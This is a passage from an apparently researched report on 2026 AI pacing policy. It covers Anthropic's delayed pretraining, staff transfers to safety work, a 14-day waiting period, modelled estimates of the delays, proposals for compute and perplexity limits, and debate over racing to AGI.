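On 30 November Anthropic went further and postponed pretraining its next generation of models, the stage in which they learn from a huge body of text, from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company would use the six weeks or more to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

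Anthropic had also paused general releases of new leading models until it had better filters against misuse. It had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

In the preceding months the company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. In September, 北京商报 had reported that about 150 product engineers were moving to security and reliability.

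These transfers are good evidence of shared skills. Anthropic evidently expects people who build training systems to be useful in safety work without years of retraining. Moving engineers to related work is one way around the late shortage of specialists that Byrnes had expected. But Nolan does not break the transfers down by destination. Someone who runs a large training system can probably secure it or build a monitor for it, but that is weak evidence that they can work out what an AI ought to value.

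A transfer also differs from hiring because it takes effort away from capabilities while adding it to safety. How much this slows capabilities is harder to judge. Gan's model measures research by computing power, and a team that loses a tenth of its people but keeps all its chips may lose much less than a tenth of its speed. The same shared skills would let the engineers return to capabilities work later with what they had learned.

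### Waiting periods

Anthropic's most novel step is a rule that it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it.

The rule lets Anthropic use the new model for safety research from the first day, so for two weeks safety researchers have a better assistant than their colleagues do. This is a direct form of differential progress, but it requires someone to decide what counts as safety research. Training a critic model to find bugs, for instance, could count as scalable oversight or as building a better programming tool, and a company in a race has a reason to call it oversight so that the work can go ahead.

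A stricter version avoids most of this problem. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed that a developer send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, but training could continue in the meantime. The post argued that if the wait also blocked training, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and unused ideas for better training would pile up and cause a jump in capabilities afterwards.

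### How much time the steps buy

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, by the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic had not stopped its other research. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

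The group expected more from the waiting period, provided that companies kept it up all the way to very advanced AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. These are the delays:

| Length of wait | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
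|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because every new model has its own wait. It is less than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated the total without accounting for that work. If six more generations lead to an AI that nobody can stop, and researchers make no progress during the waits, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days.

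The effect of such delays can be roughly estimated from Gan's baseline. Leaving aside the extra exposure, three more days of safety research would reduce the later risk by less than 1%, 37 days by about 10%, and a year by 64%. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock pointed out that his proposals would not provide it.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing Anthropic's position in the market, so his claim is compatible with Lifland's estimate for dangerous capabilities. Investors did not seem to mind, though. Nolan reported that shares of Anthropic, which had just gone public, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

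Meanwhile AI progress had sped up. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it had before. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If a model generation that used to last six months now lasts three, a 14-day wait recovers less than a sixth of the lost time.

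The loss would matter less if AI had also doubled the speed of safety research, because researchers would then get as much done in three months as they used to in six. Such a speedup looks more likely for problems with a clear score than for conceptual ones.

### Who has to slow down

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so an American slowdown would not be enough. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international agreement, and resume only if the talks failed and China was determined to race. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

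They also disagree about what a law should limit. Johnson reported that Amodei was open to capping the computing power companies use for AI research, but preferred to block the training or release of models that lack matching safeguards, because companies would then have a reason to develop them. Lifland prefers the cap, and expects that blocking models would require regulators to make contested judgments about which ones are safe enough, because no one can assess the risk well. A cap would probably have to be severe, since in Gan's model the pace of progress depends on the square root of research computing, and cutting that computing by three quarters would only halve the pace.

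Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed another limit: developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity, a measure of prediction error, until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass some concrete milestone. This would tie the speed of capability research to progress in interpretability and oversight. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought it would help but preferred other measures, partly because a developer could stay within the limit by building a very capable model that predicts text badly in some trivial respect, such as never using the letter Z.

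All of these rules apply to the whole industry. In Gan's model, restraint by a single company achieves far less. If one of three companies slows down a little, the others keep their speed, and if it slows down a lot, they slow only partway. A voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not last, because each company would gain by breaking it. In September six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but according to Gan it has no penalties and does not limit speed. Constantin noted that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

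Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful about rivals. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whether or not the other races. *Against racing to AGI* lowers each side's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, to allow for catastrophes. But even then, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, so racing is still the better response to a rival that races. Their case against racing therefore depends on whether a country can influence its rival's choice, through cooperation or deterrence. They are unsure what a country should do if it knows that its rival will race.

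Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic will not adopt the 60-day wait on its own.

### The cost of leading

Other critics say Anthropic is helping to cause the race it wants to slow. In November, shortly before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the coalition accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signers ranged from safety researchers to supporters of faster progress.

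Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes part of this. He calls his strategy a "race to the top": show that responsible practices are possible, and use competition to spread them. He asks people who choose Anthropic over other employers because of a safety practice to tell those employers why, and says that after a few people do, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. The strategy works best for the leading company, but, he writes, "being ahead also accelerates the field."

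Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such a company draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the benefits of the first race don't make up for the harms of the second. GPT-3 soon drew in competitors, which supports the worry about the second race.

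Compared with that, a median delay of 2 to 3 days is very small, and it is well below Christiano's estimate of the speed-up from ChatGPT's release alone. Amodei also says that the race to the top still has some effect, though a weaker one, when a company is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall some way behind its rivals and keep some of its influence over them, and the case for staying at the frontier depends on how much it would keep.
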